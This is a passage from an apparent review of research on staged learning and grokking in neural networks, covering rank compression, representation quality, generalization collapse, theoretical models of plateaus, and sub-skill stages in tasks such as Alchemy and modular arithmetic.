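Truong trained multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks without attention, on addition and multiplication modulo 59. In the main experiments, Truong held the overall size of the weights constant, at a different value in each set of runs. The effective rank of the weights representing the input numbers was typically 3 to 5 times as high at the jump as at the end of training. In the addition networks that generalized fastest, the rank fell from about 50 to about 7. This compression ended a median of 17,000 steps after the jump for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, about as long as the networks had taken to reach the jump.

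Measurements taken at the jump can also make different solutions look nearly identical. Two of the addition settings had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at the jump, but 42 and 12 after long training. The network that ended at 42 never quite reached perfect test accuracy.

The size of the error depends on the network. In transformers trained to convergence, the reading at the jump was typically only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value, although compression still finished about 27,000 steps later. Truong also compared two transformers that differed only in whether they used LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales a network's internal values. At the jump, compression was 87 percent complete without LayerNorm and 25 percent complete with it. This comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages. A control experiment with criteria fixed in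 advance ruled out the explanation Truong had suspected, that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs.

In some of the multilayer perceptrons, the effective rank stayed at about 22 after the jump and fell to about 4 only much later. A researcher who stopped before that drop would have recorded the wrong final value.

### Measures that change before the jump

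Effective rank falls mostly after the jump in many of these networks, but other measures change before it. Truong cites a measure of how much a network's units agree on one frequency, which changed about 1,700 steps before the jump. That figure came from the first version of Sivasankar's paper, on modular addition. Sivasankar has since withdrawn that version's claims that the measure predicts grokking and captures its cause, and the current version omits the addition analysis. In new experiments on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, the measure changed an average of 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps before the jump, respectively.

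This kind of lead is weak evidence that a measure has detected the generalizing circuit. In all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that grokked, the network memorized its training set before the jump, and on average memorization led the jump by more than the frequency measure did. Any quantity that changes during memorization will therefore also change before the network generalizes. The measure also predicted timing poorly. Across runs of the same task, the step at which the units came to agree had a correlation of only 0.18 with the step at which the network grokked.

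Sivasankar's experiments show that the measured date of a change can depend heavily on how a researcher looks for it. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to adding exponents if every number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If a network uses this structure, its internal activity forms regular waves when the answers are listed in order of their exponents, but looks scrambled when they are listed as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sivasankar analysed the same activity in both orders. Agreement between units reached a fixed threshold earlier in exponent order in 59 of 60 networks. Agreement also started higher in exponent order, but after a correction for this, the change still appeared earlier in that order in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime.

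Someone who listed the answers in the usual order would therefore have dated the change too late, and in some runs would have missed it completely. Even when the answers are in the right order, the measure covers only one layer. When Sivasankar removed that layer from an addition network in earlier work, accuracy fell by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. The agreement that the measure detects might accompany the main computation without being part of it.

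### Representation and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, used measures that don't require the algorithm to be known. They divided each network into two parts. The encoder, which is everything up to the last layer, turns an input *x* into a list of numbers *φ*(*x*), its representation. The readout is the last layer, a matrix *W* that turns the representation into a score for each answer:

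scores = *W* *φ*(*x*)

They measured the quality of a representation by projecting it onto a smaller, random set of dimensions and checking whether flat boundaries could still separate inputs with different answers. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. A lower value indicates a cleaner representation.

On modular addition, permutations and a third task, the critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and network, about 20 to 80 percent of the fall measured on training examples happened before test accuracy began to rise. On unseen examples, the figure was 5 to 50 percent. Meanwhile, training adjusted the readout in a direction that favoured the training examples over unseen ones. This bias was largest during the plateau and shrank as the network generalized. It was much smaller in comparison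 runs without grokking.

If acquisition is a lasting change in what a network can do, the slow improvement of the representation fits that definition better than the sudden jump does. A researcher could test whether the representation is ready by freezing the encoder during the plateau and fitting a new readout to the same training examples. If the new readout answers unseen questions correctly, the encoder already contains what the task requires, and the later jump shows only that the network's own readout has improved. If the new readout fails, the representation probably isn't ready.

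On unseen examples, half or more of the improvement came after accuracy had begun to rise, so the results don't support the stronger claim that the network has learned everything before the jump. The figures for unseen examples are more relevant because a network could also separate its training examples by memorizing them. Acquisition in these networks seems to begin during the plateau and continue through the jump. The averages come from only three seeds per setting, so the exact shares may change.

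Chou and colleagues also found a case of delayed generalization that should probably not count as acquisition. An earlier experiment had produced grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training on only 1,000 of its 60,000 images and starting with weights more than four times as large as usual. During the plateau, newly fitted readouts became less accurate, so training was damaging the representation. The delay disappeared when Chou and colleagues removed the unusual settings. The late rise in accuracy came from these settings, and there was no sign that the network had gradually discovered a better way to recognize digits.

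### Generalization that is later lost

If training stops soon after a jump, it is hard to tell whether the change lasts. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks for up to 10 million steps. One was a multilayer perceptron trained on 1,000 MNIST images without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at around step 1,000,000 and later collapsed, though it still classified every training image correctly. A small transformer that had learned modular addition also lost its ability to generalize. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse "anti-grokking".

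Anti-grokking occurred without any change to the training data, unlike the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues predicted, in which a network loses its general solution after the training set shrinks. The digit network was also trained without weight decay, so the efficiency theory makes no prediction about it. When Prakash and Martin added a small amount of weight decay, the network's accuracy fell only slightly.

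It is unclear how far the digit network's accuracy collapsed. The abstract describes a return to chance, which would be about 10 percent for ten digits, but the accuracy curve ends at about 50 percent. The experiment also used the kind of training setup that Chou and colleagues criticize, with few images and starting weights eight times the usual size. The addition result therefore matters more, because modular addition is a task on which researchers have identified a real general procedure.

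Prakash and Martin propose a warning sign that requires no test data. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and check whether any direction is still much stronger than chance would produce. They call such a direction a correlation trap. In the digit network, they found no traps at peak accuracy and an average of 7.5 in the first layer after the collapse. However, the table in their previous paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), lists one trap per layer at the peak, so it is uncertain whether the traps appear before the decline or only with it. They detect the traps with Martin's own software.

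### Why small tasks allow a fuller explanation

Researchers have explained the jump in modular addition more completely than a jump in any other setting. They know the correct rule, can test every possible input, and can remove the suspected mechanism to see whether performance falls to chance. They can also retrain the network hundreds of times with little compute.

Another advantage, described in *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026), is that researchers can calculate the best score any learner could achieve. On an addition table for ten symbols, Ootani withheld every equation that began with a particular symbol. Since the symbols are arbitrary, the remaining equations don't reveal what that symbol means, and the highest score to expect on the test is 71 percent. Without this calculation, a network that reached 71 percent would seem to have only partially learned the rule.

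Repeated runs are necessary even in this setting. Ootani reports that changing only the computing environment, and so how numbers are rounded, changed whether the network grokked for 16 to 19 percent of seeds. The changes went in both directions, and the overall share of runs that grokked stayed about the same. Rounding errors may therefore explain why a particular run jumped at a particular step.

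Some of the findings also hold for larger networks. Ootani trained models with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights on the same small tasks, and none scored significantly above the calculated limit. At every size, networks took longer to generalize when the same symbol stood for different numbers in the two input positions. But the effect of weight decay changed with size. With very little weight decay, 10 of 12 networks grokked at the smallest size but only 1 of 12 at the largest.

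These experiments enlarged the network but kept the task small, whereas a language model learns many skills at once from more text than anyone can list in full. It sees much of that text only a few times, so it may never go through a separate period of memorizing everything. Because researchers usually don't know the rule behind a skill, they can't calculate the highest possible score or choose in advance the right way to read the model's internal activity. Nanda and colleagues could delete everything except five frequencies and still have a network that added correctly, but for most abilities of a language model, nobody knows which parts to keep.

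## Mathematical models that produce stages

Some researchers explain jumps by simplifying a network until they can calculate how it changes throughout training. Such a model shows that a particular cause is enough to produce a particular curve, but not that the same cause operates in a language model with a similar curve, because other causes may produce it too. In some of these models the network acquires something new at the jump, while in others the curve looks much the same although nothing in the network changes suddenly.

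### One pattern at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Two such layers can compute only what a single layer can, because the product of two matrices is another matrix, but they learn differently.

The training data contain patterns of different strengths. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants is a stronger pattern than the difference between birds and fish, because it accounts for more of the data.

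How well the network has learned a pattern depends on a product *u* = *ab*, where *a* and *b* measure how strongly each of the two layers represents it. The training signal for *a* is proportional to *b*, and the signal for *b* is proportional to *a*, so while both are tiny, neither changes much. If they start out equal, then

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)/*τ*

and therefore

*u*(*t*) = *s* / (1 + (*s*/*u*₀ − 1) exp(−2*st*/*τ*))

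where *s* is the strength of the pattern, *u*₀ is the starting value and *τ* is the unit of time. The curve is S-shaped. Take a strong pattern with *s* = 2 and a weak one with *s* = 1:

| Starting value *u*₀ | Strong pattern half learned | Weak pattern half learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | *t* = 1.9 | *t* = 3.5 |
| 0.000001 | *t* = 3.6 | *t* = 6.9 |

In both rows, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 1.1 units of time for the strong pattern and 2.2 for the weak one. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the rise, so with small enough starting weights the rise can be arbitrarily short relative to the plateau. In the second row, the network has learned 90 percent of the strong pattern by *t* = 4.2 but doesn't reach 10 percent of the weak one until *t* = 5.8. The loss barely changes between those times.

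Depth alone is enough to produce stages, since a network with a single layer does not learn in stages. Starting from zero, the single-layer network's learning curve is *s*(1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)), which rises fastest at the beginning and reaches 90 percent of its final value at *t* = 2.3*τ* for every pattern.

These stages are real acquisitions, because the network's outputs hardly separate birds from fish before the second jump and do separate them afterwards. But *u* is already growing during the plateau. From the start, it grows by a constant factor per unit of time, which would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

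The model also explains how learning can make some answers temporarily worse. Once the network has learned what animals have in common, it predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because one of the two animals in the data can. The prediction weakens again when the network learns to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues proved that single-layer networks never make this kind of error.

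The exact formula requires uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights arranged so that the patterns don't interfere. Simulations from ordinary small random weights came close to it. A nonlinear network on the same task did too, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this match probably depends on the task.

### Finding the relevant inputs

Sparse parity is a harder case, because partial knowledge of the answer seems not to help. Each input is a random list of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at *k* positions, which the network has to identify. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two correct positions and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than chance.

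Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of small network on this task. The error usually stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then dropped quickly, although in some networks with a different type of unit it fell steadily from the start. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if the networks were searching blindly during the plateau until they got lucky. The timing of the drop also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

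The training signal already differs between relevant and irrelevant inputs at the first step. Suppose a single unit adds up five inputs, two of them relevant, with weights of 1. It outputs the sum if this is positive and zero otherwise. The signal for the weight on input *xᵢ* is the average of *xᵢ* times the correct answer, counting only the cases in which the unit is active. If *xᵢ* is relevant, it appears twice in that product and cancels out, since *xᵢ*² = 1, leaving a single input. If *xᵢ* is irrelevant, the product contains three inputs. Whether most of the inputs are positive correlates more strongly with a single input than with a product of three, so the signal is 3/16 for relevant inputs and −1/16 for irrelevant ones.

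Barak and colleagues call this difference in size a Fourier gap. In general, the unit has a gap of *γ* if its on-off state correlates with every product of *k* − 1 relevant inputs more strongly, by at least *γ*, than with any product of all *k* relevant inputs and one irrelevant input. In the example, *γ* is 1/8. For larger problems it shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −(*k* − 1)/2, so the signal weakens but does not vanish.

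An idealized network shows why the error stays flat while the weights change. The network has 300 inputs in three groups of 100, with one relevant input in each group. It computes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. Training does not change the irrelevant weights, and it increases each relevant weight at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The three relevant weights therefore stay equal, and their shared value *w* follows d*w*/d*t* = *w*², so *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), with time scaled so that *w* becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

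| Share of training time | Relevant weights | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 49.8% |
| 80% | 5 | 47% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 95% | 20 | 6% |

The relevant weights have doubled by the halfway point, but the 99 other inputs in each group still outweigh them. Barak and colleagues proved that when *k* is at least 3, the share of time spent above 49 percent error approaches 100 percent as the groups get larger.

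Their proof for a more ordinary network requires special starting weights and enough examples per step for the relevant inputs to stand out after one step. In experiments, networks learned the task even with one example per step, which the proof doesn't cover. These networks were trained on fresh examples throughout, so their jumps were abrupt learning. When the team reused a small training set and added weight decay, the same task produced grokking.

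### Smooth curves made of jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn many discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful quanta first. It needs the *k*-th quantum with a frequency proportional to *k* to the power −(*α* + 1). If every missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss whenever the network needs it, the avoidable loss after *n* quanta is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta the network still lacks. That sum is roughly proportional to *n* to the power −*α*, so the loss follows a smooth power law even though each quantum is all-or-nothing.

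The same effect appears with only five skills of equal weight. Suppose a network is halfway through learning them at steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each follows an S-curve that goes from 12 to 88 percent in ten steps:

| Step | Second skill | Third skill | Fourth skill | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 25 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 40% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
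| 35 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 60% |
| 40 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 70% |

The average rises by 10 points in every row, so a smooth average doesn't disprove stages. It doesn't support them either, since five skills that all improved slowly and in parallel could produce the same average. If the S-curves were further apart, plateaus would appear in the average, as they do with two patterns in a deep linear network.

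Michaud and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism works when the data have the right structure. They trained networks on 500 sparse-parity tasks that appeared at different frequencies. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, but the overall loss followed a power law.

The theory fits language models less well. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. According to the theory, these tokens depend on several quanta, but a single skill that improved gradually would produce much the same pattern. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. According to the paper, the theory assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. The paper offers an alternative that comes closer to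 published measurements.

### A grokking curve without a sudden change

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows a grokking curve in a network with a single linear layer. A teacher network of the same kind generates the correct answers, and a student network learns to imitate it from examples. The student's answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold *ε*.

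The test loss depends equally on every difference between the student's and the teacher's weights, while the training loss depends mostly on differences along directions where the training examples vary a lot. Training removes these differences first. The remaining differences are along directions where the examples hardly vary, so they add little to the training loss but still contribute fully to the test loss.

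Let *ρ* be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, with *ρ* below 1. Late in training, the test loss is about 1/(1 − √*ρ*)² times the training loss, and both shrink roughly as exp(−*rt*), where *r* = 4*η*(1 − √*ρ*)² and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. After the training loss has crossed the threshold, the test loss still has to shrink by the factor that separates them. The delay is the logarithm of that factor divided by *r*:

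delay ≈ log(1/(1 − √*ρ*)) / (2*η*(1 − √*ρ*)²)

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps with ten examples per input and about 71,000 steps with 1.1.

The test accuracy rises in an S-curve even though the loss falls steadily. The share of answers within the threshold is 8 percent at a loss of 100*ε*, 25 percent at 10*ε*, 68 percent at *ε* and 99.8 percent at 0.1*ε*. Nothing special happens in the network when the loss passes *ε*, so Levi and colleagues call the jump an artifact of how they define accuracy. The student does acquire the teacher's rule, but throughout training.

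*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found similar delays in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. Adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs made the delay longer.

The choice of test points can also create a delay. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of points. If one group has more points close to the true boundary, those points push the learned boundary away from it, and the learned boundary returns extremely slowly. Accuracy on ordinary test points was perfect within about 100 passes through the data, but in the same setting, accuracy on points very close to the true boundary rose, dipped, and recovered only after about 100,000 passes. Vedantam and colleagues state that this isn't grokking in its usual form. Their analysis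 assumes that a straight boundary through the origin separates the groups perfectly.

### Fixed and changing features

Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking to a shift from a "lazy" phase, in which training mainly adjusts how the network combines its nearly random features, to a "rich" phase, in which the features themselves change. A linear model can't undergo this shift because it can't learn new features. If this explanation is right, the late rise in test performance reflects a real acquisition.

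Barak and colleagues showed that no small set of fixed features, combined with weights of limited size, can handle every sparse-parity problem, so a narrow network that learns such problems must adapt its features. On other tasks, generalization can be delayed even when the features stay fixed. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) observed this in a two-layer network after freezing its random features and training only the output layer.

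Xu and colleagues also note that nobody has yet proved the lazy-to-rich account from start to finish. One earlier proof established a sharp transition between the two phases but did not show that the network generalizes after it.

### How long the delay lasts

Xu and colleagues gave a complete proof for ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Their model has far more weights than training examples. The examples determine only some combinations of the weights, and training fits those quickly. The other combinations keep their random starting values, which make predictions on new inputs inaccurate until weight decay removes them. At learning rate *η*, weight decay of strength *λ* shrinks them by a fraction *ηλ* per step, so the delay before predictions improve grows in proportion to 1/*λ*. In one of the settings they tested, with *ηλ* = 0.0001, their bound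 implies that the test loss stays high for at least 12,000 steps, or at least 120,000 with a tenth of the weight decay.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the correct rule exactly, that there are enough training examples, and that the starting weights are large compared with those of the correct rule. It applies even when the correct rule always gives the answer zero, so a model can show a long grokking delay while learning only to output zero.

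Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a similar law for modular arithmetic. Like the efficiency theory of grokking, it assumes that the memorizing solution has larger weights than the general one. The delay is then proportional to

(1/*ηλ*) × log(squared norm when memorizing / squared norm after grokking)

With *ηλ* = 0.001 and the measured ratios of 7.5 to 28.5, the predicted delay is 2,000 to 3,400 steps, multiplied by a constant that the law does not specify. Across 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay and learning rate much as predicted. Forecasts made from the law at the moment of memorization were off by 35 percent on average.

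The derivation treats the network as nearly linear around the memorizing solution. Formally, this approximation requires a width far above 2,000, but the networks were 128 wide. Truong and colleagues argue that the condition is stricter than necessary, because the weights shrank almost exactly as a linear model predicts. The law also can't explain grokking without weight decay. Its predicted delay becomes infinite as *λ* approaches zero, but Power and colleagues' division run generalized with weight decay switched off.

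Both theories predict that halving the weight decay will double the delay, although networks trained on modular arithmetic build a new procedure and the ridge model only loses what remains of its initial weights. This relationship is therefore evidence of what controls how fast the change happens, but not of what the network has learned.

### A true phase transition in a copying head

An induction head relies on an earlier head that records, at each position, which token came before. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied how such a previous-token head forms in a network with one attention layer. They described the head's attention as a mixture of two patterns, one spread evenly over all tokens and one focused on the previous token, and calculated which mixture the training data favour.

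Whether the focused pattern appears suddenly or gradually depends on how the network turns its internal scores into attention. Standard transformers use softmax, which gives every token a positive attention weight and makes the weights sum to 1. With softmax, the even pattern and a strongly focused one are both locally stable. At about 300 training sequences, the focused pattern becomes the better of the two, and the favoured solution jumps to it without passing through the mixtures in between. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. With linear attention, which uses the scores directly, the focused pattern develops gradually as the training data grows.

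The jump here is a real change of mechanism, and it appeared in networks trained in the usual way as well as in the calculation. But the theory gives a separate result for each amount of training data, so it doesn't predict when a head will form during a single run. It also assumes a very wide network, long sequences of random tokens, noisy answers and direct training on the copying task, whereas language models learn to copy as a by-product of predicting text.

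### What the shape of a curve can rule out

Papers on grokking usually plot training time on a logarithmic axis, which can create a plateau by itself. A quantity that shrinks by 0.01 percent per step is at 99 percent of its original value after 100 steps, 90 percent after 1,000, 37 percent after 10,000, and almost zero after 100,000. On a logarithmic axis, it seems to stay flat and then collapse, but on an ordinary axis it falls fastest at the beginning. The S-curve of a deep linear network starts with a plateau even on an ordinary axis. Replotting the loss on an ordinary axis therefore shows whether it really began to fall faster during training.

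The test loss can rule out other explanations. The test loss never rises in Levi and colleagues' model without weight decay, so that model can't explain Power and colleagues' division run, in which the loss on unseen equations rose for most of the plateau. A temporary fall in accuracy is less informative, because it can occur both in a deep network learning to separate birds from fish and in a linear classifier whose boundary has drifted.

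Even when the loss itself plateaus on an ordinary time axis, then drops and stays low on a large test set, the curve shows only that the network's predictions improved greatly within a short time. In sparse parity, the weights on the relevant inputs grew throughout the plateau, but the error curve did not show this.

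## Tasks built from known sub-skills

A network learning sparse parity only has to find which inputs matter. Researchers can also build a task from several sub-skills and score each one separately. When the overall score jumps, they can check which sub-skill improved at the same time.

Saha and colleagues did this with Alchemy, a game that Wang and colleagues published in 2021 to test learning agents. The player changes a stone by applying coloured potions to it. Stones differ in colour, size, roundness and reward value, which makes 108 possible stones. Each round has its own "chemistry", in which only eight of these stones occur. These eight form the corners of a cube, and a potion turns a stone into one at a neighbouring corner. The potions come in three pairs, one for each axis of the cube, and the potions in a pair undo each other.

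Saha and colleagues gave a four-layer transformer with about 2 million weights a list of example moves from one chemistry, then a stone and a potion, and trained it to name the resulting stone. They held out a tenth of the chemistries for testing, so the network could not succeed by memorizing chemistries. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

In one version of the task, the examples leave out one pair of potions. The remaining moves connect the stones into two separate groups of four, which are opposite halves of the cube. The questions are about the missing potions. These always lead from one half to the other, so the network has to work out how the halves connect.

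### Splitting the accuracy into factors

Saha and colleagues defined three events. *A* means that the network's answer is one of the eight stones in the examples, *B* that it is in the correct half, and *C* that it is exactly right. Since every exactly right answer is also in the correct half, and every answer in that half is one of the eight, the accuracy is a product:

P[*C*] = P[*A*] × P[*B* | *A*] × P[*C* | *A* and *B*]

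The vertical bar means "given". Each state of partial knowledge gives a particular accuracy:

| What the network can do | One of the eight | Correct half | Exact match within that half | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among all 108 stones | 7% | 50% | 25% | 0.9% |
| Pick out the eight stones | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Also find the target within the correct half | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
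| Also choose the correct half | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network learned to restrict its answers to the eight stones between about epochs 20 and 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Exact match within the correct half rose between epochs 100 and 240. The last thing the network learned was to choose the correct half, between epochs 220 and 320. It could therefore identify which stone in the opposite half was the target while it still chose the wrong half about 50% of the time. Between epochs 100 and 200, it chose the correct half less often than before.

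Saha and colleagues trace this odd order to the reward values. In every chemistry, one corner has a reward of +15, its three neighbours have +1, the next three corners have −1, and the corner opposite the first has −3. A potion always changes the reward by one level, so a stone's reward limits which stones a potion can turn it into. From the +15 stone, a potion can lead only to one of the three +1 stones, two of which are in the starting half and one in the opposite half. A network that picks among the three at random chooses the correct half only a third of the time, but when it does, its answer is always exactly right.

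From a +1 stone, the reward rule leaves four candidates, the +15 stone and the three −1 stones. Each half contains two of them, so a random pick within the correct half is right only half the time. If the network uses the reward rule, exact match within the correct half should therefore rise earlier for questions about +15 and −3 stones than for questions about the other six. Saha and colleagues found this pattern. Early in training, when the network chose a stone that the reward rule allowed, it was right about a third of the time for +15 and −3 stones and about a quarter of the time for the others, as expected from random picks among the allowed stones.

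### Combining moves and taking them apart

In the composition task, the examples show all 24 single moves in a chemistry, and the question asks for the result of two to five potions in a row. The middle event is learning to answer with a stone that can be reached from the starting stone in that number of moves. Three stones qualify for two or four potions, and four stones qualify for three or five, so a network that has learned only this will score 33 or 25 percent. The network restricted its answers to the eight stones within about 30 epochs and to the reachable ones by about epoch 90, and only then learned to give the exact target. The number of potions did not noticeably affect the timing.

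The decomposition task reverses this. The examples show only sequences of two to five potions, and the question is about a single potion. The network found the eight stones in fewer than 20 epochs, then stayed at 12.5 percent accuracy, with longer plateaus for longer sequences. The factors show that it had not yet learned which four stones a given potion can lead to. Soon after it learned this, it also got the exact answer. Saha and colleagues looked for a step in between, such as narrowing the eight candidates to six, but the scores for such steps rose at the same time as the score for the four stones.

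The researchers conclude that the network composes moves robustly but has trouble decomposing them. Some of the difference may come from the design of the tasks. Two moves along the same direction of a cube cancel out, so five potions never amount to more than three net moves, and longer composition questions may be barely harder than short ones. Going from two to five potions also lengthens the input much more in the decomposition task, from 581 to 3,605 tokens, than in the composition task, from 270 to 273, because there are far more sequences to list. Longer inputs could delay learning even if decomposition itself were no harder.

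### Freezing one layer at a time

To find out which layers the later stages depend on, Saha and colleagues froze one layer partway through training and kept training the rest of the network. They repeated this at ten-epoch intervals for each of the four transformer layers and for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. They counted a stage as complete when its score reached 95 percent and stayed there for three more epochs.

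In the task with missing potions, freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage substantially delayed both later stages. The choice of half was delayed more, and in many of these runs the network never learned it within the 1,000-epoch limit. Later freezes caused shorter delays, and freezes after a certain point caused none. Freezing the embedding layer had little effect. The other two tasks showed a broadly similar but less uniform pattern.

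The delays show that these layers still had to change after the first stage, but not what they had to learn. A layer might contain the mechanism for choosing the half, or it might only have to adapt to changes elsewhere in the network. Researchers have located a circuit for modular addition, but not for any of the Alchemy stages.

### Whether the named parts are the right ones

The product of the three factors always equals the accuracy, because the chain rule of probability holds for any events nested this way. So even though the product matches the overall accuracy curve, this is not evidence that the network divides the task as the researchers did.

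Other divisions fit too. Suppose the middle event were "the answer is a neighbour of the starting stone" instead of "the answer is in the correct half". Random guessing among the eight stones would then give 3/8 for the middle factor and 1/3 for the last, whose product is again 12.5 percent. With this division, the network first learns which stones are neighbours and then which neighbour is the target, so the same run goes from coarse to fine, whereas with the earlier division it seemed to learn the fine distinction first.

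A network could also solve the task without using halves. In the examples, two potions work on each stone, and the target is the only other stone on which the same two potions work. A network that learned to match stones this way would find the correct half and the exact target at the same time. The actual network reached them at different times, which is evidence that this method did not produce the earlier stage, but the network may have used it to finally solve the task.

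*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on arithmetic often learned sub-skills in the reverse order of the standard procedure, such as higher-place digits before lower-place ones, or learned several in parallel. A researcher who assumed that networks learn addition from the units upwards would have attributed the stages to the wrong digits.

The Alchemy scores also count only the network's top choice. If the probability it gives to the correct half rises slowly from 45 to 55 percent on most questions, the score for choosing the correct half can jump from near zero to near 100 percent. The scores are therefore more reliable evidence of the order of the stages than of how sudden they are, though counting only the top choice can affect the order as well.

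The main results come only from runs that reached near-perfect accuracy. For each version of the task, Saha and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings with three seeds each, for a total of 54 runs. With missing potions, every run completed the first two stages, but only about 7 percent (around four runs) completed the last. Success rates for composition ranged from 30 to 70 percent and did not decline steadily as sequences got longer. For decomposition, the success rate fell from 100 percent with two potions to 13 percent with five. Because many of these settings were poor choices, the figures don't estimate how often a well-tuned network fails.

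Most failed runs went through the stages in the usual order but never finished the last one. In decomposition with five potions, however, some failed runs learned to find the exact target within the correct half before they learned to choose that half. All the errors in these runs had rewards that the reward rule allows, so Saha and colleagues suspect that the network got stuck using that rule. Training settings can therefore change the order of the stages as well as their timing.

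Saha and colleagues deliberately used only a small model and left out chemistries with missing edges. They call for a fuller study of training settings and leave open whether large language models go through similar stages.

### Partial solutions during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu found that networks often solve an easy part of a task while the loss is on its plateau. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and has to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It quickly learned to copy the first number but got most of the sums wrong. When the task was to put a list in a specified order, the network produced the right items in the wrong order. When adding numbers of up to four digits, it learned the leading digit of the answer first. That digit is always 0 or 1, and the leading digits of the two inputs are usually enough to determine which.

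During the plateau, the network also repeated itself. On the pair-sum task, the share of outputs identical to the next one rose to about 80 percent in the first 50 training steps. The internal activity at different output positions became almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Repetition in the training data did not cause this, because the network also used only a few different tokens in each answer on another task, where neighbouring outputs in the training data were never equal.

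To compute a sum, the network needs to attend to two particular inputs. The share of attention on the relevant positions was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those positions by 10 from the start of training, the network learned faster. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted much longer. The plateau disappeared when they gave the network a trained network's attention pattern and trained only the later layers. Giving it the trained network's embeddings or feedforward layer, which processes each position separately, did not remove the plateau.

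These interventions are more informative than the freezing experiments on Alchemy because they show what the layer had to learn as well as when it had to change. According to Gopalani and Hu, it is still an open question why networks learn the right attention pattern so slowly.

The earlier experiment on filling in tables gives an even more precise check of what the network did during its plateau. Gopalani and colleagues generated each entry by adding two products of random numbers between −1 and 1. Answering zero for every missing entry would give an average squared error of 2 × (1/3)², or 0.222. The network's error on missing entries was 0.224 during the plateau, and it didn't change when Gopalani and colleagues made all the attention heads spread their attention evenly. After the drop, the same intervention raised the error from 0.013 to 0.218, almost back to its plateau level, while the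 error on the visible entries stayed small. The jump was therefore in one of the two sub-skills, filling in missing entries, and that sub-skill depended on attention.

### Stages that match whole strategies

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) compared a network with complete strategies rather than with parts of a single strategy. The training sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each sequence had its own probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

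Take the sequence A B A B A B A B A. A network with no strategy gives A and B equal probability as the next symbol. One that counts single symbols sees five As and four Bs, and predicts B with a probability of about 44 percent. One that counts pairs sees that B followed A all four times. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate that symbol *j* follows symbol *i* is

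(*c* + 1) / (*N* + *k*)

where *c* is how often *j* has followed *i*, *N* is how often any symbol has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of different symbols. Here this gives B a probability of 5/6, or 83 percent.

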